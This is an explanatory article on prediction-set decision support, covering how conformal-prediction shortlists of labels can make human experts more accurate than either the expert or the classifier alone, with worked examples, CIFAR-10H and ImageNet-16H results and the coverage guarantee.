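# How a classifier's shortlist of labels can make a human expert more accurate than either alone

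## The labelling task, the two parties and the image datasets

Decision support based on prediction sets combines a person with a machine-learning model on classification tasks, in which each case must receive exactly one label from a fixed list. The model narrows the list to a few candidates, and the person picks one. Research on the method took shape in 2022. Most of it uses photographs of everyday objects and animals, because there are large public records of how people label such pictures without help. The central question is whether a person choosing from the shortened list can be more accurate than both the model and the same person unaided.

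In the literature, the "expert" is the person who looks at the case and gives the final label. The term describes this role rather than the person's skill, and the experts in most of the studies are crowd workers paid small sums to label pictures online. The other party is the classifier, a trained model that gives every possible label a score between 0 and 1 for each case. A higher score means that the model rates the label as more likely to be true.

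### The task and its notation

Here, x is one case, Y is the full list of labels, and S(x) is the prediction set, the subset of Y that the system recommends to the expert for that case. For example, x might be a small, blurred photograph of a cat, and Y might hold ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classifier scores dog at 0.48 and cat at 0.44, and the other eight labels share the remaining 0.08. A system that recommends only the top label gives the expert "dog", which is wrong, while one that recommends every label with a score above 0.2 gives the set {cat, dog}. The expert then has two options to weigh instead of ten, and the choice may be easy if the shape of the ears is visible at all.

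Coverage is the share of cases in which the classifier's set of labels contains the true one, so a system whose sets include the true label for 950 of 1,000 photographs has a coverage of 95%. The designer chooses in advance the miscoverage rate α, which is the share of cases whose true label may be missing. A method called conformal prediction then uses held-out labelled cases to choose a score threshold that keeps coverage close to 1 − α. A larger α gives smaller sets, so the expert has fewer wrong labels to reject, but the right one is missing more often.

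In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) first require that using the system does not lower the expert's average accuracy. They write this as A(S) ≥ A(Y), where A(S) is the expert's accuracy when choosing from the sets and A(Y) is the same expert's accuracy when choosing from the full list. A system that always recommends all ten labels meets this requirement but is useless, so they look for the system with the highest A(S).

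Complementarity is a stricter requirement. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, define it as the expert with the system being more accurate than both the expert alone and the classifier alone. In symbols, A(S) must exceed both A(Y) and A(f), where A(f) is the classifier's own accuracy. The comparison with the classifier matters because improving on the expert alone is sometimes very easy. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that in many studies people improved simply because they received advice from a model more accurate than they were. They could have gained by copying the model every time, and then it is hard to see why a person should be involved, except for legal and ethical reasons.

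De Toni and colleagues observe that in most applications the expert may have information about the case that the classifier's input lacks. They concede that without this information, one could argue that complementarity is not worth pursuing.

Some authors use "complementarity" differently. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, compare a human–machine pair with a pair of humans and a pair of machines. This differs from comparing an expert who uses the system with the expert and the classifier each working alone. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, use the word to mean that when the person's own list of candidates misses the true label, the AI's set recovers it with high probability. A system could do well by that measure even if the person's final answers remained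 less accurate than the classifier's.

### Why advice in the form of one label often falls short

Machine advice is usually a single label, which the person may accept or overrule. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 cases. A person who always accepts its label also gets 90 right. To do better, the person has to overrule it and correct more errors than they introduce. Someone who overrules it twelve times, correcting five of its ten errors but replacing seven correct labels with wrong ones, ends up with 88 right. Even a competent person can lose accuracy this way, because improving on the classifier depends on recognising which of its labels are wrong.

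An expert who knows that the classifier is right 90% of the time still doesn't know when to trust it, because its accuracy varies from one kind of case to another, as Straitouri and colleagues stress. An expert who doesn't adjust their trust to match may do better working alone. Researchers have tried to help by showing the model's confidence, explaining its outputs and calibrating it, which means adjusting its scores to match how often it is right. De Toni and colleagues judge the results of these studies inconclusive. Steyvers and Kumar also find mixed results. In some experiments the person and the AI together beat either one alone, while in others the AI would have done better by itself.

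People can sometimes judge well when to rely on an AI, though. Steyvers and Kumar discuss experiments in which participants made many such decisions and could use the AI's advice selectively. In one, participants considered their own confidence, the AI's confidence and its overall accuracy, and their strategy was close to optimal. The older finding of "algorithm aversion", in which people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it err, came from studies that asked participants for a single decision about whether to delegate and did not show them its consequences. But the encouraging results came from fairly simple laboratory tasks. Steyvers and Kumar warn that in complex industrial or military systems, a user who does not fully understand the machine may resort to relying on it indiscriminately.

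A human and a classifier can miss complementarity in two ways. The human may rely on the classifier poorly, or their answers may not contain enough distinct information, in which case even perfect judgement about when to trust the machine would not help. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues studied the second problem by using a statistical model to merge labels that people and classifiers had produced separately. In one set of results, on mildly distorted images, the correlation between a human's and a machine's underlying judgements was around 0.4, compared with around 0.7 between two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. People and classifiers thus tend to mislabel different pictures, so one can sometimes correct the other. But a mixed pair beat both the human pair and the machine pair only where the human and the classifier had fairly similar accuracy.

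In the same experiments, on images with the second-highest level of distortion, merging only the human's label and the classifier's label gave an accuracy of 0.769, averaged over five classifiers. Adding the classifier's scores for all the labels raised it to 0.830. This gain shows that the scores contain useful information missing from the top label, though not that a person would use them equally well, since a formula did the merging. In the cat photograph, for example, the single recommendation "dog" doesn't show that cat scored almost as high.

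### Where the recommended subset came from

The idea of recommending a subset of labels has roots in research on how people choose. Straitouri and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s to the 1990s, including work by Wright and Barbour and by Beach, which observed that people with many options tend to narrow them down before making a final decision. A prediction set does this initial narrowing for the expert, who can then focus on the few labels that are hard to tell apart. Straitouri and colleagues expect the reduced effort to matter most where the work is tedious, or where it needs domain knowledge and specialists are scarce.

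They also had a precedent from medicine. In clinical text annotation, medical experts find the concepts in a doctor's notes and match them to entries in a very large vocabulary. Levy and colleagues studied this task in 2021 and concluded that recommending several options may improve overall accuracy more than recommending one. They also noted that an annotator who is free to ignore the recommendations must judge well when to do so, which raises the same problem of trust as single-label advice.

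Two papers then applied conformal prediction to this problem in 2022, each describing the other as recent or concurrent work. Straitouri and colleagues proposed a strict system, meaning one that accepts only labels from the prediction set, and searched for the value of α that gives the expert the highest accuracy. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, used a lenient system, in which the expert may also choose a label outside the set. They objected to single-label advice because it gives experts no way to gauge the model's uncertainty. They kept α fixed and reduced overlarge sets by giving the expert some cases without a set, which allowed smaller sets for the remaining cases.

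The two papers also rest on different kinds of evidence. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller ran experiments in which people saw the sets. Straitouri and colleagues used a model of an expert's choices to calculate what the expert would do with the sets, and they state that no real expert used their system.

Both proposals differ from an older approach called algorithmic triage, or learning to defer, in which a rule assigns each case to either the classifier or the expert to label alone. In the strict system of Straitouri and colleagues, the expert labels every case, choosing from a set of labels that the classifier provides. The two approaches can coincide at the extremes, because the classifier in effect decides when the set has only one label, and the expert decides alone when it has all of them.

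### CIFAR-10H

Researchers studying these shortlists need to know which labels people confuse when they work alone, so they need many people to label the same images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected such labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures (32 by 32 pixels). There are 1,000 test images in each of the ten classes from the cat example. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 human judgements, an average of 51 per image.

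The judgements came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of 2,571 participants labelled 200 images, 20 from every class, by clicking one of ten labels arranged around the picture. Participants were asked to be quick and accurate but had no time limit. After every 20 images they labelled an obvious one as an attention check, and Peterson and colleagues dropped the 14 participants who scored below 75% on these checks. Participants earned $1.50 for a session of about 15 minutes.

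Peterson and colleagues wanted to use the data differently, to train classifiers on the whole spread of human answers to an image, so that a network would learn, for example, that a certain cat looks a little like a dog. Low-resolution images suited that purpose because people make so few errors on sharp pictures of clearly distinct objects that a few answers per image would reveal very little. Even at low resolution, the task is not hard. Straitouri and colleagues put the average accuracy of an unaided person on CIFAR-10H at about 0.947, and the three classifiers they paired with this person scored between 0.928 and 0.964. Both parties are already accurate, so any improvement has to come from avoiding roughly five errors in every hundred images.

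CIFAR-10H records how people label images when choosing among ten labels. None of them saw a prediction set, so researchers have to infer how people would choose between only two of those labels. They usually start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each label for each true label.

### ImageNet-16H

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues built a harder test, which later papers call ImageNet-16H. They took 1,200 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, in equal numbers from 16 classes: five animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck) and six household objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They distorted every photograph with phase noise. An image can be described as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, and phase noise shifts each pattern by a random amount, which breaks up the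 outlines of objects. The noise level ω sets how large the shifts can be. They distorted each photograph at four levels, 80, 95, 110 and 125, which produced 4,800 images.

The 145 participants gave 28,997 labels, at least six for each image, and rated their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues also recorded the scores of five well-known image classifiers, each in four versions with different amounts of extra training on the noisy images, so later researchers can pair the same people with a weak or strong classifier.

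De Toni and colleagues used one of the stronger versions, a VGG-19 network after ten passes through the noisy training images. They report its accuracy alongside that of a simulated expert working alone. The expert's answers follow a confusion matrix that they estimated from the real participants' labels.

| Noise level ω | Classifier alone (VGG-19) | Expert alone (simulated from real labels) | Classifier's lead |
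|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 95 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.036 |
| 110 | 0.857 | 0.771 | 0.086 |
| 125 | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.189 |

Noise lowers people's accuracy much more than this classifier's. The two are level at the mildest distortion, but the classifier leads by almost 19 percentage points at the harshest. A result from ImageNet-16H is therefore hard to interpret without its noise level, because at ω = 125 an expert could gain a lot just by deferring to the classifier. Some of the labels treated as correct may also be wrong. They come from ImageNet, and De Toni and colleagues caution that they rest on majority votes among human annotators.

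Several later studies used ω = 110. Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, chose it because people at that noise level succeed sometimes but not always. They report an accuracy of 0.760 for real people working alone, close to the simulated 0.771. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) covers the three lower levels and omits 125 because people perform poorly there. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) describes 110 as the highest noise level available, although images at 125 exist.

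## Why choosing from a set can beat both the expert and the classifier

### Coverage times accuracy on covered cases

Under a strict system, the expert can be right only when the prediction set contains the true label. Such a case is covered. On an uncovered case every available label is wrong, so even a perfect expert fails. The accuracy of the expert with the system, or team accuracy, therefore splits into two parts:

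A(S) = P(covered) × P(right, given covered) + P(uncovered) × P(right, given uncovered)

The last factor is zero, which leaves

A(S) = C × p

where C is the coverage and p is the expert's accuracy on covered cases when choosing from the set. Straitouri and colleagues use this identity to estimate the expert's accuracy. They average over all the cases in a sample, but uncovered cases add nothing to the total.

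Team accuracy therefore cannot exceed coverage. At 95% coverage, an expert who is right about 94.7% of the time unaided, like the one on CIFAR-10H, could barely improve. Raising α usually raises p but lowers C, so it improves team accuracy only while p rises proportionally more than C falls.

### A worked example

Suppose an expert working alone labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly and a classifier labels 850 correctly. The prediction sets contain the correct label for 970 of the images.

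| | Images | Expert alone is right | Expert with the sets is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 970 | 782 | 920 |
| Uncovered | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 920 |

With the system, the expert loses 18 correct answers because the sets for those images lack the true label. On the covered images, the expert alone would get 188 wrong. The shorter lists help the expert get 138 of those 188 right, so the total is 800 − 18 + 138 = 920 correct answers. This assumes that removing wrong labels never turns a right answer on a covered image into a wrong one. The identity gives the same result, since coverage (0.97) times accuracy on covered images (920/970, or 94.8%) is 0.92.

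To match the classifier, the expert must be right on 850 of the 970 covered images, or 87.6%. As long as every set includes the classifier's top label, every image the classifier gets right is covered, so its own accuracy on the covered images is also 87.6%. The classifier gets the 30 uncovered images wrong too, so they don't put the team at a disadvantage. To beat the classifier, the expert only has to be more accurate on the covered images than someone who always picks the top label.

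The 18 lost answers do count against the team in the comparison with the expert alone. To match the expert's unaided score, the team must label 800 of the 970 covered images correctly, or 82.5%. It must correct 18 of the expert's errors to match the expert and 68 to match the classifier.

The team can also outscore the classifier by at most 120 images, the number on which the true label is in the set but is not the top label. The expert might find the true label on 102 of them and reject a correct top label on 32 other images, for a net gain of 70. Sets with one label prevent the expert from replacing a correct label that the classifier scored far above the rest. An expert who receives single-label advice and may overrule it can still make that mistake.

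### From the classifier's accuracy to the expert's

The example shows that a gain is possible, but the designer still has to find sets that produce one. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* builds sets using a threshold λ between 0 and 1. Each set contains the classifier's top label and every other label with a score of at least 1 − λ. At λ = 0, the set holds only the top label, so the expert has to give the classifier's answer and the team is exactly as accurate as the classifier. At λ = 1, the set holds every label, so the expert is in effect working alone.

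One extreme threshold is equivalent to using the classifier alone and the other to using the expert alone, so the best threshold is at least as accurate as either. This holds for any expert and any classifier. But if the best threshold is one of the extremes, the team only matches the better of the two. Complementarity requires a threshold between the extremes that is strictly more accurate than both.

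The argument also depends on the top label always being in the set. The usual conformal rule includes only labels that pass the threshold, so a strict threshold can leave a set empty. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* lets the expert choose from all the labels in that case. With the strictest thresholds, almost every set is empty and the expert again works alone. Relying on the classifier alone is no longer one of the options, so the guarantee covers only the comparison with the expert.

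Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, prove that under certain conditions a human choosing from an algorithm's shortlist is strictly more accurate than either alone. The algorithm shows the human its top k of n labels, so k = 1 is the algorithm alone and k = n is the human alone. Each ranks the labels with some random error, which the paper represents with the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of labels it puts in the wrong order. In this model, if the human and the algorithm make independent errors and are equally accurate, showing two labels always gives higher accuracy than either alone.

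In one setting of this model with three labels, the human and the algorithm are each right 66.5% of the time on their own. The algorithm's top two labels include the true one in 91.0% of cases, and when they do, the human picks it 76.1% of the time. Together they are right in 69.3% of cases, almost three percentage points more than either alone.

Two practical problems weaken the endpoint argument. One is that the designer has to choose the threshold from a limited number of labelled cases. The threshold that looks best on those cases may do worse on new ones than simply using the classifier or the expert. Straitouri and colleagues bound this loss, assuming that their model of the expert's choices is correct. With m labelled cases and an accepted chance q that the guarantee fails, the chosen threshold falls short of the best one by at most

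2 × √(ln(m/q) / (2m))

With 1,200 cases and q = 0.1, the values in the main simulations, the bound allows a shortfall of 12.5 percentage points. The team in the worked example beats the classifier by only seven points, so the guarantee alone would not establish complementarity with this much data. The bound is deliberately cautious, though, and in the simulations the chosen threshold came very close to the best one.

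The other problem is that experts may be free to answer outside the set, as they are under a lenient system. The term for uncovered cases is then no longer zero, and the expert in the example could recover up to 18 correct answers. But the expert could also reject a set that contains the true label. If this turns 19 right answers into wrong ones among the 970 covered images, the expert has lost more than they could recover. One-label sets also work differently, because a team that can overrule them no longer has to match the classifier.

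### How the gain depends on each party's accuracy

Straitouri and colleagues simulated experts and classifiers of varying accuracy on artificial tasks with ten labels. The table shows the simulated expert's accuracy with the system and, in brackets, how many percentage points higher it is than that of the expert or classifier alone, whichever is more accurate.

| Expert alone | With a 0.3 classifier | With a 0.5 classifier | With a 0.7 classifier | With a 0.9 classifier |
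|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.41 (+11) | 0.58 (+8) | 0.75 (+5) | 0.91 (+1) |
| 0.5 | 0.55 (+5) | 0.68 (+18) | 0.80 (+10) | 0.93 (+3) |
| 0.7 | 0.72 (+2) | 0.79 (+9) | 0.87 (+17) | 0.95 (+5) |
| 0.9 | 0.90 (0) | 0.91 (+1) | 0.95 (+5) | 0.98 (+8) |

In every row, the team's lead over its more accurate member is largest where the expert and the classifier are equally accurate. When both have an accuracy of 0.5, they reach 0.68 together, but an expert at 0.9 gains nothing measurable from a classifier at 0.3. When a 0.9 classifier helps a 0.3 expert, the team reaches 0.91, which is 61 percentage points above the expert alone but only one point above the classifier alone.

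Donahue and colleagues find that working together helps more when the human is the more accurate of the two. In their three-label model with two labels shown, a human who is right 66.5% of the time still gains from an algorithm that is right only 59.6% of the time. But when an algorithm that is right 66.5% of the time is paired with a human who is right 62.1% of the time, the pair is slightly less accurate than the algorithm alone, even though the two are closer in accuracy. A good algorithm almost always includes the true label in its top two, so improving it further adds little, whereas a better human directly improves the final choice.

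The simulations by Straitouri and colleagues show no such pattern. An expert with 0.5 accuracy and a classifier with 0.7 accuracy reach 0.80 together, and an expert with 0.7 and a classifier with 0.5 reach 0.79. The difference from the earlier pattern probably comes from the size of the sets. If every set has two labels, a weak human has to decide every case, including those where the classifier is nearly certain. If set size varies, the classifier can settle those cases with a single label and leave the human only the doubtful ones.

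This also explains why the gain disappears when the classifier is very accurate. The team's accuracy can exceed the classifier's by at most C − A(f), the share of cases in which the true label is in the set but is not the top one. If nearly every set has one label, this share is close to zero and the expert has almost nothing to decide. Larger sets would give the expert more to decide, but also more chances to reject a correct top label.

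### When the expert and the classifier make the same errors

A human and an AI may both be accurate yet gain little from each other if they fail on the same cases. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) separates the cases where only the AI is wrong, called the opportunity, from those where only the human is wrong, called the risk. It measures the overlap in their errors by covariance, which is positive when they fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent.

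In the worked example, the expert alone makes 200 errors and the classifier makes 150. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 30 images. The expert alone would then get 102 of the 120 covered images with a wrong top label right. The 138 corrections would come from the 170 images where the classifier is right and the expert alone is wrong, a correction rate of 81%.

Suppose instead that the errors coincide on 90 images, with coverage and both parties' accuracy unchanged. Working alone, the expert now gets only 42 of those 120 images right, and only the expert is wrong on another 110. If the team corrects 81% of these 110 errors and none of the shared ones, it gets 871 images right and loses most of its lead over the classifier. If the expert working alone got all 120 wrong, the team could exceed 850 only by correcting some shared errors.

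A set of labels can correct some errors that the expert and the classifier would both make alone, depending on which wrong labels they prefer. Suppose both mislabel a photograph of a cat, with the classifier choosing dog and the expert choosing deer. The set {cat, dog} removes deer, so the expert may well pick cat. If the expert also leans towards dog, the same set keeps the label that misleads them. Straitouri and colleagues tested an extreme version of this, in which an expert whose tempting wrong label is excluded always picks another wrong one. Narrowing the list then gives no benefit unless it leaves only the true label.

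The paper's main simulations may overstate the method's benefit, because the same real image can be hard for both the expert and the classifier. The simulated expert's preferences depend on the true label and not on the particular image, so a blurred photo of a cat is no harder for the expert than a sharp one.

How often this happens varies by task. On ImageNet-16H, human and classifier judgements are only moderately correlated. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark that tests vision models on images unlike their training data, reports a similar result using error consistency. This measure compares how often two parties are both right or both wrong with how often that would happen by chance. Identical patterns of error score 1, and people and models scored between 0.15 and 0.45.

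Skin images give a less encouraging example. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) collected 190 images that their neural networks consistently misclassified and 80 that every network got right. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed the images without seeing the recorded answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with those answers was 0.61 on the easy images and 0.08 on the hard ones. Some images were too blurred to diagnose. The results show that long experience may not help with the images that classifiers get wrong. They don't show how common such shared failures are in ordinary practice, because the hard images were chosen for the networks' errors.

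### When the expert adds no information

An expert can improve on a classifier that uses its information well only by knowing something that the classifier's scores don't reflect. If the top label is the most probable one given all the information available to both, choosing another label lowers accuracy on average. But even when both have the same photograph, the expert may notice a shape that the scores don't reflect.

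Donahue and colleagues study an extreme case, which they call anchoring, in which the human treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth and departs from it only at random. They prove that the team is then always less accurate than the algorithm alone if the algorithm leaves out any labels, because the human's choices add only noise. In the three-label example, anchoring cuts the team's accuracy from 69.3% to 55.2%, even though neither the human nor the algorithm is less accurate alone. Weaker anchoring still allows a gain when the sets are small.

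In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model partial overlap. The human and the AI each combine clues about an unknown quantity, and overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. Someone who combined all the clues correctly would always gain from new ones, though less as overlap grew. But people who mistake shared evidence for independent confirmation count it twice. When overlap is high, the harm from double counting always outweighs the benefit of the AI's advice. Even when overlap is low, the AI alone eventually does better than the assisted human if the AI keeps improving and people keep using it the same way.

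Amin and colleagues model numerical estimates and advice that people may weigh as they like, so their thresholds don't apply to strict prediction sets. A strict set rules out some answers altogether, which limits the damage when an expert weighs advice poorly, but it cannot supply information that neither the expert nor the classifier has.

### What Byun and Wilder prove and measure

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies how much correlated errors matter when people don't know how good the AI is. In the basic model, a person estimates a number from their own signal and the AI's. The person knows how the two signals vary together but not how closely the AI's signal follows the truth. Byun and Wilder look for a rule for using the AI's signal that is guaranteed to do better than ignoring it, for any AI quality the person considers possible.

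Such a rule exists if the AI's signal has at least some positive relation to the truth and the two parties' errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. With positively correlated errors, a rule that gives the AI's signal positive weight can offer this guarantee only if

γ < δ × Var(human signal, given the truth) / Var(human signal)

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the two errors, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's signal and the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the human's signal that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and the noise share is 40%, γ must be below 0.2. Halving the noise share halves this limit, so the limit on shared error is stricter when the human is more accurate. Byun and Wilder prove similar results for yes-or-no investment decisions, and for numerical estimates whose errors need not be normally distributed.

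Even with positive correlation, a person who knows exactly how both signals relate to the truth can gain from any information the AI adds to their own. This matters for prediction sets because a designer with enough labelled cases can measure the team's accuracy at each threshold instead of guessing the AI's quality. Byun and Wilder also require less than complementarity as defined here, since the person must improve on their own unaided estimate but need not beat the AI.

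They then measured how closely the errors of two OpenAI language models, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, correlated with human errors on two collections of human forecasts. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data series, the baseline correlation was 0.963. Part of this may come from surprising events, which make nearly all forecasts wrong in the same direction. The correlation was 0.216 for forecasts of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

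Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors differ more from people's, for example by telling a model to argue against the obvious view or to correct likely human mistakes. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation between the errors negative. This was the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, which changed the correlation from 0.216 to −0.338. Combining the human and model forecasts then gave a mean squared error of 0.00490, compared with 0.00524 for the best achievable from the human forecasts alone. On ForecastBench the same prompt lowered the correlation to 0.498, but the error fell only from 0.154 to 0.153.

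## Building the set with conformal prediction

Under a strict system, the expert's accuracy cannot exceed the coverage of the sets, so a designer needs a way to control coverage. The classifier's scores alone are not enough. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that these scores are not guaranteed to be accurate probabilities, so a network that scores its top label at 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered in the 1990s, corrects for this by comparing the scores with known answers. In the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, the designer sets aside a calibration set of m labelled cases not used to train the classifier.

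### From calibration cases to a threshold

After choosing the miscoverage rate α, the designer takes four steps:

1. For each calibration case, subtract the classifier's score for the true label from 1. The result is the case's nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier rated the true label as unlikely.
2. Sort the m nonconformity scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
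4. For a new case, subtract the classifier's score for each possible label from 1, and put the label in the set if the result is at or below the threshold.

With m = 99 and α = 0.1, the position in step 3 is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest nonconformity score is 0.85, the set includes every label that the classifier scores at 0.15 or more. The table applies this rule to the blurred cat from earlier and to two other invented images.

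| Image | Classifier's scores | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | dog 0.48, cat 0.44, deer 0.04, the other seven 0.04 in total | {cat, dog} |
| Ship at sea | ship 0.93, airplane 0.04, the other eight 0.03 in total | {ship} |
| Dark smear | bird 0.14, frog 0.13, deer 0.12, cat 0.11, dog 0.11, horse 0.10, airplane 0.10, truck 0.07, automobile 0.06, ship 0.06 | empty |

### Empty sets

The classifier is least certain about the dark smear, yet that image's set is empty because no label reaches 0.15. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, points out that empty sets become common only when α is higher than it needs to be. If a classifier is right on 96% of cases and the designer sets α to 0.1, coverage is about 90%. Every non-empty set contains the classifier's top label, so coverage can fall six points below the classifier's accuracy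 only if at least 6% of the sets are empty. The classifiers that Straitouri and colleagues paired with CIFAR-10H are about this accurate, so a designer who tries different values of α on that dataset will soon get empty sets.

An expert can't choose from an empty set, so a strict system needs a rule for these cases. The simplest is to add the classifier's top label. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this rule and notes that it preserves the coverage guarantee, since enlarging a set can't remove the true label. But in a strict system, the expert looking at the dark smear would have to answer "bird", which the classifier scored at 0.14. The expert would have no way to tell that this label scored much lower than the one in {ship}, which scored 0.93.

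*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* instead gives the expert the full list. In the example with the 96% classifier, this raises the coverage of the sets the expert sees from 90% to at least 96%, so α no longer describes how often the true label is missing.

A middle way is to gradually relax the requirements for each label until no set is empty, while adding as few extra labels as possible. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016), the source of the rule based on 1 minus the score, suggests this method and recommends it when finding the ambiguous cases matters. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) treats an empty set as an abstention, meaning that the system makes no suggestion.

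### The guarantee and why it holds

For any classifier, split conformal prediction guarantees that

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(m + 1)

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, coverage lies between 90% and 91%. The lower bound requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Cases drawn independently from the same source meet this condition. The upper bound also requires that no two nonconformity scores are equal.

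The proof is a counting argument. Like the 99 calibration cases, the new case has a nonconformity score for its true label, although nobody knows that score yet. Since every order of the 100 cases is equally probable, the score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The set contains the true label exactly when this score is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, which means it is among the 90 smallest of all 100. The probability of this is 90/100. For other values of m and α, the rounding in step 3 can raise the probability above 1 − α by up to 1/(m + 1). If α is too small for the number of calibration cases, as with α = 0.005 and 99 cases, the position in step 3 is higher than m, and the method has to include every label.

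The coverage guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the classifier. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even if the scores were random noise, the sets would still reach their coverage, but the labels in them would be random. With ten possible labels and 90% coverage, such sets would need nine labels on average. A poor classifier therefore gives the expert larger, less useful sets with the same coverage.

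*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) describes the same procedure as a series of statistical tests. For each possible label, the method tests whether the new case would look out of place among the calibration cases if that label were true. If it would not, the label enters the set. The paper also shows that any method that guarantees this coverage for every exchangeable source of data must have the form of a conformal predictor. A designer who wants the guarantee without further assumptions can therefore change how labels are scored, but cannot use a fundamentally different method.

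### Choosing α after seeing the calibration cases

In the counting argument, the 90th position is fixed before anyone sees the scores. A designer who wants to help an expert would rather try many values of α and keep the one that gives the expert the highest accuracy. The threshold is always one of the m calibration scores, so there are only m to try. But as Straitouri and colleagues explain, the guarantee requires α to be independent of the calibration set, and the threshold that looks best may have done well partly by chance on those 99 cases.

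Straitouri and colleagues therefore use a different statement, about coverage given the calibration set. Once the designer has computed a threshold, its coverage on future cases is a fixed but unknown number. Another calibration set would have produced a slightly different threshold with different coverage. If no two scores are equal, these possible coverages follow a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve for quantities between 0 and 1:

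coverage, given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, m + 1 − k)

Here k is the position from step 3. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03. If some scores are equal, coverage is at least as good as this distribution implies, according to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022).

The original guarantee covers only the average over calibration sets, so coverage with a single set can fall well below the target. With 30 calibration cases and a 90% target, true coverage has about a 15% chance of being below 85% and about a 4% chance of being below 80% (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of coverage as α(1 − α)/(m + 2), where α is the target error rate and m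 is the number of calibration cases, so making the calibration set about four times as large halves the standard deviation. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using around 1,000 cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90%.

The designer can use the Beta distribution to calculate how many cases are needed for coverage to lie within a tolerance ε of 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, where δ is the accepted chance of failure.

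Strictly, the Beta distribution applies only to a threshold whose position the designer fixed in advance. If the designer instead picks the best of m thresholds, the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. One way to ensure this is to divide δ by m, which requires more data or a wider tolerance. Zwart similarly distinguishes exact guarantees for a rule chosen beforehand from rough comparisons among many rules. He proposes setting aside a separate set of labelled cases and using it only to check the system after the threshold is fixed.

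In practice the problem may be small. Straitouri and colleagues found that the best α varied little from one calibration set to another. Their bound on the accuracy lost by choosing an imperfect α, given earlier, doesn't rely on the coverage guarantee and would hold for any family of sets controlled by a single number. Once the designer has tuned α this way, the expert's accuracy depends on how well the designer estimated it for each value of α, and the conformal guarantee contributes little.

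### Nested sets

Raising α lowers the threshold, which can remove labels from a set but never add any. As the threshold rises for the cat photograph, dog enters the set at 0.52, cat at 0.56 and deer at 0.96. Each set contains the one before it, so the sets are nested.

Nesting keeps the search for α manageable because an image with ten possible labels can have at most eleven different sets, however many thresholds the designer tries. If removing wrong labels never makes an expert less accurate, nesting also makes it easier to use the expert's choices at one threshold to predict their choices at another.

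The drawback is that most combinations of labels can never appear. No threshold gives the set {cat} for this photograph, because dog has a higher score. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three labels ranked 1, 2 and 3, where the only possible sets are the empty set, {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. If including label 1 leads the expert to make errors, the system can't remove it and keep the other two.

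### Other ways to score a label

The counting argument works for any nonconformity score, so designers can replace "1 minus the classifier's score" with another score. Using only a label's rank gives top-k sets, which have the same size for every image. Three other rules adjust the set size to each image.

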